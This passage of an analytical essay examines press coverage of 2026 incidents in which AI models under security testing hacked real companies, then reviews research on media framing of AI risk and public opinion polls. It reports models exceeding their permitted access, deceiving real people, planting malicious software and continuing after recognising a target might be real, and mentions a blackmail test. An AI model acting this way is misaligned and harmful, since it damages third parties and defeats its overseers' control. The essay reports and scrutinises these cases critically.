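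The Pakistani article also understated the event. It reported that Google's security team had "intercepted" three incidents in which a model "attempted" unauthorised access. But the model had succeeded, and Google learned of it from Irregular about two months later. Google said the model had stopped on its own, but the article reported that it "was able to be controlled". Despite its alarming headline, the article gave readers unjustified reassurance that somebody had been in control.

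*Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026), published in Engadget, makes a related mistake. The headline says "escaped," but the page's own description attributes the hacks to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. People who saw only the headline got the OpenAI version of events.

Kerns, by contrast, added beneath the headline that the details pointed to human error. That was a fair account of how Gemini got online. But Anthropic's reassessment of similar tests, published twelve days earlier, had shown that a human error in the set-up is not enough to judge how well the model behaved afterwards. Judging Gemini's behavior would require its transcripts.

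The simplest coverage was accurate, and reporters working quickly could evidently avoid the word "breakout". Sabin (2026), *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, appeared in Axios within hours of the Journal's story under the headline "Google's AI hacked three companies in testing". It does not claim that the AI escaped or that the incident was the first of its kind. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) was equally plain, and its summary reported that Google had not thought the hacks required public disclosure.

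### Right in substance, wrong in detail

Several other reports were broadly accurate but contained a factual error or imprecise wording. TechCentral.ie wrote on July 23 that OpenAI's models had broken free "last week". Hugging Face had disclosed the attack that week, but according to OpenAI's later timeline, the main steps of the intrusion took place from July 10 to 12 and the first unauthorised internet access was in May.

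The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that Anthropic's systems had hacked three companies "undetected". At the time, Anthropic had reached only two of them, and neither had noticed. The malicious software was a partial exception, because the public software library where Mythos 5 had put it automatically removed it after about an hour. Anthropic was also imprecise in its own post, where it concluded without qualification that the affected organisations had not detected the activity.

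Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* included AISI's request that people interpret the case "with caution and nuance", gave the number of runs, and noted that customers could not buy the models in the form AISI had tested. But the headline puts "unsanctioned incident" in quotation marks, and AISI's post never uses that phrase, referring instead to unsanctioned "behaviour" and "action". The magazine also gave the date of the challenge as July 28, but that was the day AISI detected the problem, which had begun on July 25.

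TechSpot's full headline was *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet for months*. Google did keep the hacks quiet, confirming them only after the Journal asked, but it had known about them for about seven weeks.

None of these slips would change a sensible reader's conclusions about the risk, but merging the events and omitting "by Google's" could, because those errors affect what the incidents are evidence of.

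### Publicity or playing down?

Some critics of the stories said the companies were advertising, since a model that can break into a well-defended company must be powerful, while others said the companies were minimising a serious failure.

The documents give the first complaint some support. In its July statement, OpenAI boasts of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invites security teams to apply for access to its models. In its July post, Anthropic lists several ways in which its incidents compared favourably with OpenAI's. In later reports, both companies also cited the incidents as a reason to pace AI development, a policy that a sceptic might suspect suits companies already in the lead.

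Publicity can't explain the events themselves, though. Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently and reported it to the police before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. AISI, which sells no models, found that models from both companies had attacked real targets. AISI does have an interest in showing that its tests are worth running, but GitHub, the software platform involved, also confirmed that some of the activity broke its rules. Google had the same opportunity for publicity and did not use it. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, an expensive step if the aim was publicity.

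The complaint that the companies played down the incidents was stronger. OpenAI titled its first statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which makes OpenAI sound like a helper even though its own models broke in. Fortune (2026) reported three days later that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Anthropic's first post left out the deleted user account and gave its models more credit than they deserved.

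Both companies then published long reports that made them look worse, which makes it unlikely that they planned to hide the problem. Anthropic attributes its early mistake to its wish to disclose quickly, which is believable because it published a week after starting its review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI case with the research group Redwood Research and published separate findings. Anthropic gave METR access for a similar investigation. Early disclosure with later corrections probably serves the public better than a complete account months afterwards, if the corrections reach people who saw the first version.

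Google's defence is the weakest of the three. The company argued that it didn't need to disclose the hacks because the model had done no damage and had disconnected when it discovered the mistake. It compared the process to a bug bounty, where a company invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays them for what they find, but none of the three companies Gemini hacked had invited it. If Gemini did stop all three times, that would be better evidence of good behaviour than the single stop by Anthropic's research model, but outsiders can't check this without the records.

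Experts who commented agreed that the events were real but disagreed about what was new. OpenAI called its case unprecedented, and Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called it "possibly the first of its kind". Anthropic concluded that its own incidents were more severe examples of faults it had already seen. AISI thought the deception of real people was new, but warned that it could not yet tell how likely such behavior was outside its test.

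They also ranked the cases by different standards. Willison's "less impressive" is fair as a description of the models' hacking skill, because Anthropic's models had used only basic techniques against poorly protected systems. The Mythos 5 case looks about as bad as OpenAI's in terms of judgement, since the model went ahead in nearly half the replays even when it acknowledged that the target might be real. Delangue drew the lesson that no single company working in secret could solve AI safety. His company hosts openly available models, so he had a commercial reason to think so, but it had also caught the intruders.

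## Which AI risks do the news media emphasise, and how do they frame them?

Editors who called the models in the 2026 break-ins "rogue" framed the story as technology slipping out of human control. Journalists had framed nuclear power the same way decades earlier. Research on news coverage of nuclear power and biotechnology helps explain why the press treats a new technology as progress in one decade and as a threat in the next.

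### How the press framed earlier technologies

In the 1950s and 1960s, Americans mostly read about nuclear power as progress, with slogans such as "atoms for peace". Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, an essay by the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet, describes how this began to change in the 1970s and changed permanently after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Time magazine's cover read "Nuclear Nightmare", and reporters wrote about a runaway technology and about companies and regulators that had failed in their duties, which researchers call a public accountability frame. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, few reports mentioned that American plants had a better safety record. From 2001, the government and the industry tried to reframe nuclear power as a way to achieve energy independence, and later as a source of low-carbon electricity.

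People on both sides of a dispute can use the same frame, so a frame is different from an opinion. An ethical frame, for example, can present genetically modified crops as "playing God" or as a duty to feed the hungry. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, take this view of frames partly from the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, who had studied the framing of nuclear power.

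Nisbet and Huge asked why some technologies become major controversies and others don't. They coded 767 articles about genetically modified crops in the New York Times and the Washington Post from 1978 to 2004, scoring nine frames in each article as absent (0), present (1) or dominant (2). They counted five frames as technical, including regulation and markets, and four as dramatic, including ethics and political conflict. Regulation averaged at least 1 in four of the six periods, while conflict never averaged more than 0.63 and ethics never more than 0.38. In an earlier study, coverage of stem cell research, which became a leading national story in 2001, scored 1.02 for conflict and 0.62 for ethics.

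In their explanation, coverage depends on who is making the decisions. While regulatory agencies are handling a technology, science and business reporters cover it and write mostly about rules and products. If the dispute moves to Congress or the White House, political reporters, who are more numerous and get more space, take over and write about who is winning.

An accident or scandal can trigger that move, but it may not be enough. In 2000, the environmental campaigner Larry Bohlen had taco shells tested and found traces of a modified corn that regulators had approved only for animal feed. A Washington Post reporter checked the claim with government scientists before publishing, and Kraft Foods recalled its shells. Coverage of modified crops then reached its highest level of the period. But editors mostly left the story to business and science reporters, the disputed presidential election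 competed for attention, and regulation hardly changed.

Much early coverage of new technologies has been favorable. Nisbet and Huge cite *Biotechnology and the American Media* (Nisbet and Lewenstein, 2002) for the finding that early American reporting on biotechnology was sparse and positive. Newspapers also mostly stressed the benefits of nanotechnology, such as new materials and medicines. Framing may affect how readers see risks. NC State's *Nuance or Conflict?* describes an experiment in which a story that set scientists against each other made nanotechnology seem riskier to readers who were highly deferential to scientific authority.

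### Which risks AI news mentions

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from Allaham and colleagues, who studied English-language news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched GDELT, a database of online news, for 40 AI-related terms and obtained the text of 31,252 articles.

They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. It first picked out the 20,935 articles that described a good or bad effect of an AI system. Next, it listed the negative effects in each, finding 36,793 in 12,385 articles. Finally, it assigned each effect to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk.

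About 40% of the articles therefore mentioned a harm. This is probably a slight underestimate, because GPT-4o found an effect of AI in only 67% of the full set, while the researchers found one in 77% of a random sample of 300 articles. GPT-4o was better at categorising effects. On 300 effects that the researchers had also labelled, it scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and false cases.

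The table gives the percentage of articles mentioning each kind of risk, among the articles that mentioned any harm. The columns add up to more than 100% because one article can mention several risks. The "All" column is calculated from the paper's article counts.

| Risk | All | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm, such as lost jobs | 36 | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
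| Malicious use, such as fraud or cyberattacks | 33 | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20 | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| AI safety, failures and limitations | 19 | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 19 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 15 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 9 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

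The press wrote most about harms that people cause with AI and harms from its spread through the economy. The fourth row would presumably include the blackmail test and the 2026 break-ins, but also chatbots that give wrong answers and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. The paper reports only the seven broad categories, so it does not show how many articles were about AI acting against its makers' wishes.

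The search terms also influenced the results. They included "deepfake", "facial recognition", "predictive policing" and "autonomous weapon", which tend to return stories about misuse and discrimination. Nine of the 40 search terms came from news articles about known AI failures. A search for "artificial intelligence" alone would probably have found a smaller share of articles about harm.

The differences between countries were statistically significant for every risk except privacy. Allaham and colleagues suggest that these differences partly reflect national concerns, such as the importance of social justice in South Africa. They may be right, but some of the national samples come mostly from one or two outlets, so the differences could easily reflect the choices of a few editors. The Daily Maverick published 148 of the 206 South African articles, and the Jerusalem Post published 190 of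 the 266 Israeli ones. The Times of India and NDTV together published three quarters of the Indian sample.

### What left- and right-leaning outlets worry about

Allaham and colleagues also compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Outlets rated "right" mentioned malicious use in 43% of their articles about AI harms, compared with 36% for outlets rated "left". They also mentioned discrimination more often (36% compared with 25%) and socioeconomic and environmental harm less often (26% compared with 37%).

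Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones, but their complaints were opposite. Right-leaning outlets objected that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of color and that ChatGPT favored the left. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that disadvantaged applicants of color, and on the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition error. On AI safety, left-leaning outlets stressed unreliable systems with weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones stressed the danger of human extinction or loss of control.

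Some of these figures come mostly from a few publications. About four fifths of the "right-center" articles came from two business magazines, Forbes and Fortune, which may be why that group wrote the most about socioeconomic harm (40%). Fewer than 500 articles came from outlets rated "right", and more than half of those were from Hot Air, a conservative commentary site, and NewsBusters, which exists to criticise liberal bias in the media. Such sites could be expected to find political bias in AI too. The results therefore reflect opinionated websites more than conservative journalism as a whole.

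British research gives a milder picture. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, which found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones stressed ethics, including discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins found no evidence of strong polarisation in British headlines about AI from early 2023. Headlines leave out much of what an article argues, so the articles themselves may still disagree.

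### The coverage that researchers leave out

Low-verification coverage is mostly missing from this evidence. Allaham and colleagues used a list of established news outlets to exclude aggregators and press-release sites, which cut their 921,057 links to 178,172. The final sample included only the 31,252 links (3.4% of the original total) that their software could read. The rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages.

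*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), an earlier analysis by the same team, shows how much coverage a list like this removes. The team started with 1,218,058 articles from 21,383 outlets in 30 countries. Only 600 of those outlets were on the list, and they had published 19% of the articles. The team then dropped outlets rated as questionable, conspiratorial or satirical. The two analyses cover the same years and use nearly the same search, so their agreement that societal harms come first is not independent confirmation.

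Filtering by outlet can't cleanly separate checked stories from unchecked ones. The discarded links presumably include stories from careful trade magazines and local papers that were not on the list. AOL, which mostly republishes other outlets' stories, passed the filter and supplied 194 of the 12,385 articles about harms. Wire copy on an established newspaper's site would also have passed.

Other researchers exclude copies in other ways. Fast and Horvitz (2017) used only the New York Times in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. Nisbet and Huge used two elite newspapers and removed duplicates. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) chose popular free sites and kept MSN, an aggregator without news editors of its own, but they removed 4,827 complete or near-complete duplicates from the 15,539 articles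 they had collected. Many of these may have been the same page turning up in more than one search, so the figure doesn't measure syndication.

Removing duplicate articles from a news sample hides how many sites carried each story, which is important information about what readers see. If 200 sites carry an alarming wire story and one carries a careful correction, a sample without duplicates contains one article of each kind. Allaham and colleagues do not describe removing duplicates, so a wire story that appeared on ten sites in their sample could count ten times.

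It is unclear how the missing coverage would change the results. Sites that depend on page views have a reason to favor frightening stories, and press-release sites publish what companies want to announce. Adding both could make AI news look both more alarming and more promotional. Running the same classification on a random sample of a few thousand of the 742,885 discarded links could show the effect with fairly little effort.

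### How coverage changed after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage of AI in the six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with coverage in the six months after. They used 5,846 articles from 18 American, British and Indian sites, all among the most visited English-language news sites that don't require a subscription. The average number of AI articles rose from 132 a month to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold.

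The researchers used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes. For example, it labels a sentence in which artists warn against AI-generated images as "Warning", with the artists as the speaker. They chose labels related to danger, including risk, weapons and theft, and counted how often these appeared in sentences about AI. The share of articles with at least one such label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and "Warning" became about three times as common relative to other labels.

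The growth in the number of AI articles mattered more than the change in their content. Based on the monthly averages, the number of articles with a danger label rose from about 300 in the first half-year to about 2,260 in the second. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 1,900 in the second. Someone who read only AI news would have noticed a modest shift towards danger, while an ordinary reader would have come across such stories several times as often.

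Ryazanov and colleagues also read 400 sentences already labelled as being about danger, half from before ChatGPT and half from after. AI was the source of the danger in roughly a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. In the rest, it was neutral or helped against some other danger. These fractions cover only sentences about danger, not all AI news. The increase came partly from specific problems such as fraud and cheating in schools, but vague threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one annotator's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

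The team call the new coverage more "alarmist", but their method can't establish that because it counts justified warnings along with exaggerated ones. Researchers and executives issued more warnings in that period, including the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. An accurate news report of the letter would have added to the "Warning" count. To measure alarmism, someone would have to compare the articles with primary documents, as Sumner and colleagues did for health news.

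Trends in language that makes AI sound human are also hard to interpret. Sentences that presented AI as thinking or speaking rose from 190 to 1,011, but fell from 3.2% to 2.3% of all sentences about AI. More than a fifth of the earlier 190 came from one entertainment cliché, in which an image generator showed what "AI thinks" a celebrity would look like in old age.

### Is the press alarmist or promotional?

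Other studies have found AI news broadly favorable. Fast and Horvitz examined New York Times coverage from 1986 to 2016 and paid people to rate more than 8,000 paragraphs as optimistic or pessimistic. Optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones. But the share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control of AI more than tripled since the 1980s, though there were only 231 such mentions in thirty years.

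Most of the earlier studies that Ryazanov and colleagues review also describe the coverage as positive overall, and nearly all used articles from before ChatGPT. Timing therefore explains much of the apparent disagreement. ChatGPT gave reporters new harms to write about and led popular sites that had ignored AI to cover it. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample, for instance, came from the first six months.

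Findings also depend on which outlets a study samples. Several of the largest early studies relied mainly on the New York Times. A Dutch study found business newspapers more favorable to AI than national ones. Forbes published the most AI articles in Allaham and colleagues' sample and, before ChatGPT, in Ryazanov and colleagues' sample. Readers of business news want to know about opportunities, so a sample with many business titles will probably look more promotional.

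The researchers also measured different things, so they could describe the same article differently and all be correct. Suppose a newspaper reports that a school has bought a tutoring chatbot, praises the results, and adds one paragraph about pupils who use it to cheat. Fast and Horvitz would probably have counted the article as optimistic. Allaham and colleagues would have counted it as an article about harm, and the word "risk" in that paragraph would have been enough for Ryazanov and colleagues' danger labels.

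Studies differ on the tone of AI coverage. Garvey and Maskal found no negative bias in New York Times coverage up to 2018 or in a broader set of outlets over three months. Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage in four British and American outlets, including technology publications, gradually became more negative during the 2010s. Both findings may be right, because coverage can become less favorable and still be favorable on balance.

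Another complaint is that industry sets the terms of the debate. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen titled their British study *An Industry-Led Debate* and worried that activists, academics and the general public received too little attention. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, a 2019 follow-up by Brennen and others found that the ten most cited AI researchers received 70% of the media attention given to such experts in Britain and the United States. Articles that seem to offer many expert opinions may therefore draw on the same few people.

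ChatGPT may have increased industry's influence on AI coverage. Labels for leaders such as chief executives and politicians rose from 0.6% to 1.1% of all labels in the sentences Ryazanov and colleagues analysed. They see this as a sign that companies and governments now play a larger part in the coverage, but they didn't identify who was speaking. The change would also fit Nisbet and Huge's account of how an issue moves from specialist reporters to political reporters.

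Industry-led coverage can be alarming and promotional at the same time, for example when an article relies on an AI company executive's warning that the technology could be catastrophic. Asking whether the reporter checked the claim with anyone outside the company may be more useful than asking whether the article is alarming or promotional.

Debates about how to frame AI also go beyond risk and benefit. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They found recurring disputes about whether developers design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from large-scale training, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. In the Shambaugh story, for example, whether a reporter sees the AI as a tool or a mind affects whether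 they look for the person operating it or for the AI's own motive.

The data from Anthis and colleagues and from Allaham and colleagues end in 2024, and the data from Ryazanov and colleagues end in May 2023. All three datasets therefore miss the blackmail stories of 2025 and the break-ins of 2026, which gave reporters far more material for the runaway frame.

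## Does coverage change what the public believes about AI risk?

Researchers sometimes treat counts of warnings in news articles as evidence about readers, though these counts only describe the press. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) write that the media play a significant role in shaping opinion about AI. They first cite Fast and Horvitz's study of the New York Times, which tracked the newspaper's tone but did not survey its readers.

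Coverage could make people more worried about AI, change which harm they worry about, or leave them believing something false. Experiments have tested how coverage affects worry, but hardly anyone has checked whether readers get the facts right.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 several critics argued that warnings about AI wiping out humanity were drawing attention away from harm AI was already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public arguments about risk, recounts that the journal Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". A week later the Washington Post quoted critics who thought the worriers were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe and ignored the others.

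The critics assumed that people can worry about only so much. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this assumption on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments and preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses before collecting data. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

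Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about catastrophe, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in subject matter. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

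The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. "n.s." marks results not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing 69 hypotheses, and a dash marks a result the paper does not give.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 (n.s.) |
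| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (n.s.) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | –0.42 (n.s., narrowly) | +0.11 (n.s.) |

The headlines made catastrophe seem slightly more possible. The rise was a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, or about 6% of its range, and about 3% of the range on the ten-point scale. The capability question is also hard to interpret because it asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" a problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised after Study 1 that the question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they added separate questions about each.

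Only one of the last three rows has the minus sign we would expect if talk of extinction distracted people from present harms. It comes from Study 2, where participants rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. When Study 3 repeated the question with more people, there was no fall, and a rough calculation from its p-value rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points. It is unclear why the results differ. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated only one statement about present harms, while those in Study 3 rated all of them.

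The capability ratings for present harms rose, significantly in one of two studies, which suggests that the coverage doesn't distract people from those harms. This isn't surprising, since someone who has just read that AI might escape human control has little reason to trust it more with hiring decisions.

So the claim that warnings about extinction make ordinary people care less about present harms has little support. The critics were also concerned about money and legislators' time, which the experiments can't address because a participant can rate every risk a 9, while a research budget has to be divided among them.

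Participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, but rated the impact of both about the same. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, described people as "much more worried" about present risks. This slightly overstates the finding, because someone can think extinction unlikely and still find it alarming. The overstatement already appears in the paper's abstract, which describes respondents as "much more concerned with the immediate" risks.

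### Five headlines and months of news

Because Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, they could show that the headlines caused the change. But they measured the effect of only one sitting, which is compatible with almost any long-run effect. Suppose someone reads such a batch of headlines every week, and each batch adds 0.25 points. If half of the accumulated effect fades before the next batch, the total levels off at 0.5 points. If nothing fades, six months of reading adds 6.5 points, which is more than the whole scale. If nine tenths fades each week, the total never exceeds 0.28 points. The experiments don't show which of these is closest to the truth, because nobody asked the participants again later.

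The control group had also been reading about AI for more than a year by then, so the experiments measured the effect of five extra headlines on people who had already seen many. The first stories someone reads on a subject could easily matter more. Outside a survey, people choose their news, skip most of it and see alarming stories next to cheerful ones. Rewriting every headline in one sober style was good experimental practice, but it removed most of what distinguishes a careful outlet from a careless one.

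*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested much more exposure. It surveyed the audience before and after an hour-long event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, held at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, a co-author of both the book and the paper, gave a short talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him and took questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys.

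The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because the survey offered seven ranges and a median can only jump from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. Of the 15 people who had previously heard "a little" about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

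The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half started at 40–60% or higher. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher had said 5%. After the talk, some people may also have felt they were expected to give a higher answer, even though the poll was anonymous. So the figures can't be applied to newspaper readers. The pattern by familiarity is more useful. If newcomers move the most, stories about AI risk should change fewer minds as the subject becomes familiar, and polls since 2023 seem to fit that.

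### Which harms people care about most

Maximum difference scaling forces people to choose between risks, which a rating scale doesn't. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues used it to survey 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

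Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk did worst overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and the paper argues openly for mobilizing the public to demand regulation. The researchers had argued for talking about jobs and children before they presented the test, and they wrote the messages themselves. But they believe that AI could cause human extinction, so they would presumably have welcomed evidence that warning about extinction works.

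The method is a bigger problem than the motive. Something always comes last in a forced ranking, so the result shows only that people found the other messages more compelling, not that existential risk messages are "ineffective", as the paper concludes. Nobody signed a petition or phoned a representative during the test, and in the team's focus groups, people who cared about jobs rarely connected their own employment to politics. With only three messages per theme, one odd sentence can also lower a whole theme's ranking, as happened to mental health because of a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

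Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after leading researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. This is some of the best evidence that coverage of a single event can get people's attention. But the effect of the coverage can't be separated from that of the death and the lawsuit that followed, and searches show curiosity rather than belief.

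People can believe in a risk without ranking it as important, as the idea of agenda setting implies. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that the magazine The Argument ran from May 29 to June 3, 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

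So only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. The other 4% who ranked it there, roughly two thirds of that group, must have had other reasons. The split is approximate because the figures are rounded. The headline's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter may care a great deal about an issue they rank third.

### What polls show before and after July 2026

Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan American pollster, has asked people since 2022 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It has barely changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

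The jump in concern came in the months when the number of AI articles on popular news sites rose sixfold. Millions of people were also trying ChatGPT, and well-known researchers were issuing warnings, so the timing can't show that news was responsible. Concern then stayed flat, which is harder to reconcile with a strong news effect. Pew Research Center's 2025 poll took place about three weeks after the headlines about Claude Opus 4 and blackmail, and general concern was a point lower than the year before. But the question can't capture rising concern among people who were already more concerned than excited.

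General concern about AI stayed at about half of the public while fear of extinction fell and then rose again, so neither can be used to measure the other. In 2023, 46% of Americans told the polling company YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. By the end of 2024 it was 36%, according to YouGov data reported by MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) then found that concern had risen again since March of that year. In a later YouGov poll, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, which is not quite the same question.

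The break-ins that companies disclosed from July 2026 onwards should make a good test, since they were real, serious and widely reported, but there seems to be no poll that put the same question to the public shortly before and after. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare and that most surveys are snapshots. The closest match uses two different pollsters. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). In late September, 64% thought it was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, for the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research).

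Opinion may have changed even though the February and September figures are similar, because 16% of Pew Research Center's February respondents were "not sure", while almost everyone in the September poll picked an answer. If the unsure respondents had split like the rest, 75% would have said "too quickly" in February, and the September figure would look like a fall. Wording also matters a lot. YouGov (2026) got 71% for "too fast" in early May and a lower figure from a similar question three weeks later, with no event comparable to the July disclosures in between. The February and September polls therefore make a huge jump in concern after July unlikely, but they can't rule out a change of five points in either direction.

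A CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The break-ins would be expected to increase this fear, but the poll can't show whether they did without an earlier answer to the same question. A pollster who was already interviewing people on July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, could compare answers from before and after that day.

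Reporters often attribute poll results to causes the polls didn't establish. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* introduces the June figures with a remark about AI "escaping testing and wreaking havoc". Pew Research Center finished its interviews on June 28, 18 days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so respondents can't have been reacting to it. Coverage can also omit a poll's source. The description of *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), a story from the radio station KTRH tagged "ai-assisted", puts the share of Americans who view AI negatively at 57% without naming a pollster. A reader who compared this with the 52% from June would see a five-point rise in four months, but the questions were different.

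### Separating news from use, work and politics

News is one of several possible explanations for why people worry, and direct experience is the most obvious alternative. Between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% to 38%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Concern held steady in Pew Research Center polls, which suggests that using a chatbot did not reassure people, but two opposite effects could also produce steady figures. If a quarter of those new users became less worried, concern would fall by about three points, and alarming news that worried another 3% of the public would cancel out the drop.

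Using AI doesn't seem to reliably reassure people. Younger Americans report using and understanding AI more than older ones do, and they are somewhat less likely to expect it to reduce jobs, according to CBS News (2026). Yet Gallup's (2026) annual survey with Bentley University found that Americans, especially young adults, had cooled on AI after two years of improving attitudes. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) likewise reports that chatbot use is growing while views tilt negative, even among younger adults. This may be partly because heavy users see AI's faults for themselves, and partly because young people are more likely to be looking for their first jobs.

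Worry about jobs has risen more clearly than any other worry about AI. In Pew Research Center's polls, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026), which asked a different question, recorded a rise from 56% to 70% in less than a year, ending in March 2026. The break-ins can't explain either increase because they happened afterward.

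People may have learned about job losses from the news, from their employers or from watching AI do part of their own work. Americans in the late 2024 YouGov poll were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and the economy than about its effect on themselves. News coverage could explain this gap, since people know their own workplace at first hand and the rest of the economy mostly through the media. But people may also just be optimistic about their own prospects.

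Worry about AI also differs by party. In early 2026, 41% of employed Americans worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours, with the share at 50% among Democrats and 32% among Republicans (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). Differences in occupation could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. Party loyalty affects which outlets people follow and how they judge the coverage, so simply comparing Fox News viewers with New York Times readers would not isolate the effect of coverage.

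The Associated Press's own report on the September poll shows how easily these causes can be confused. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, give the figures accurately, then explain that the danger of AI evading human control has become a more pressing concern. The first person they quote on his main worry is Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. Either worry can lead someone to answer "too fast", so the percentage doesn't show how many people hold each one.

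### Do readers end up with false facts?

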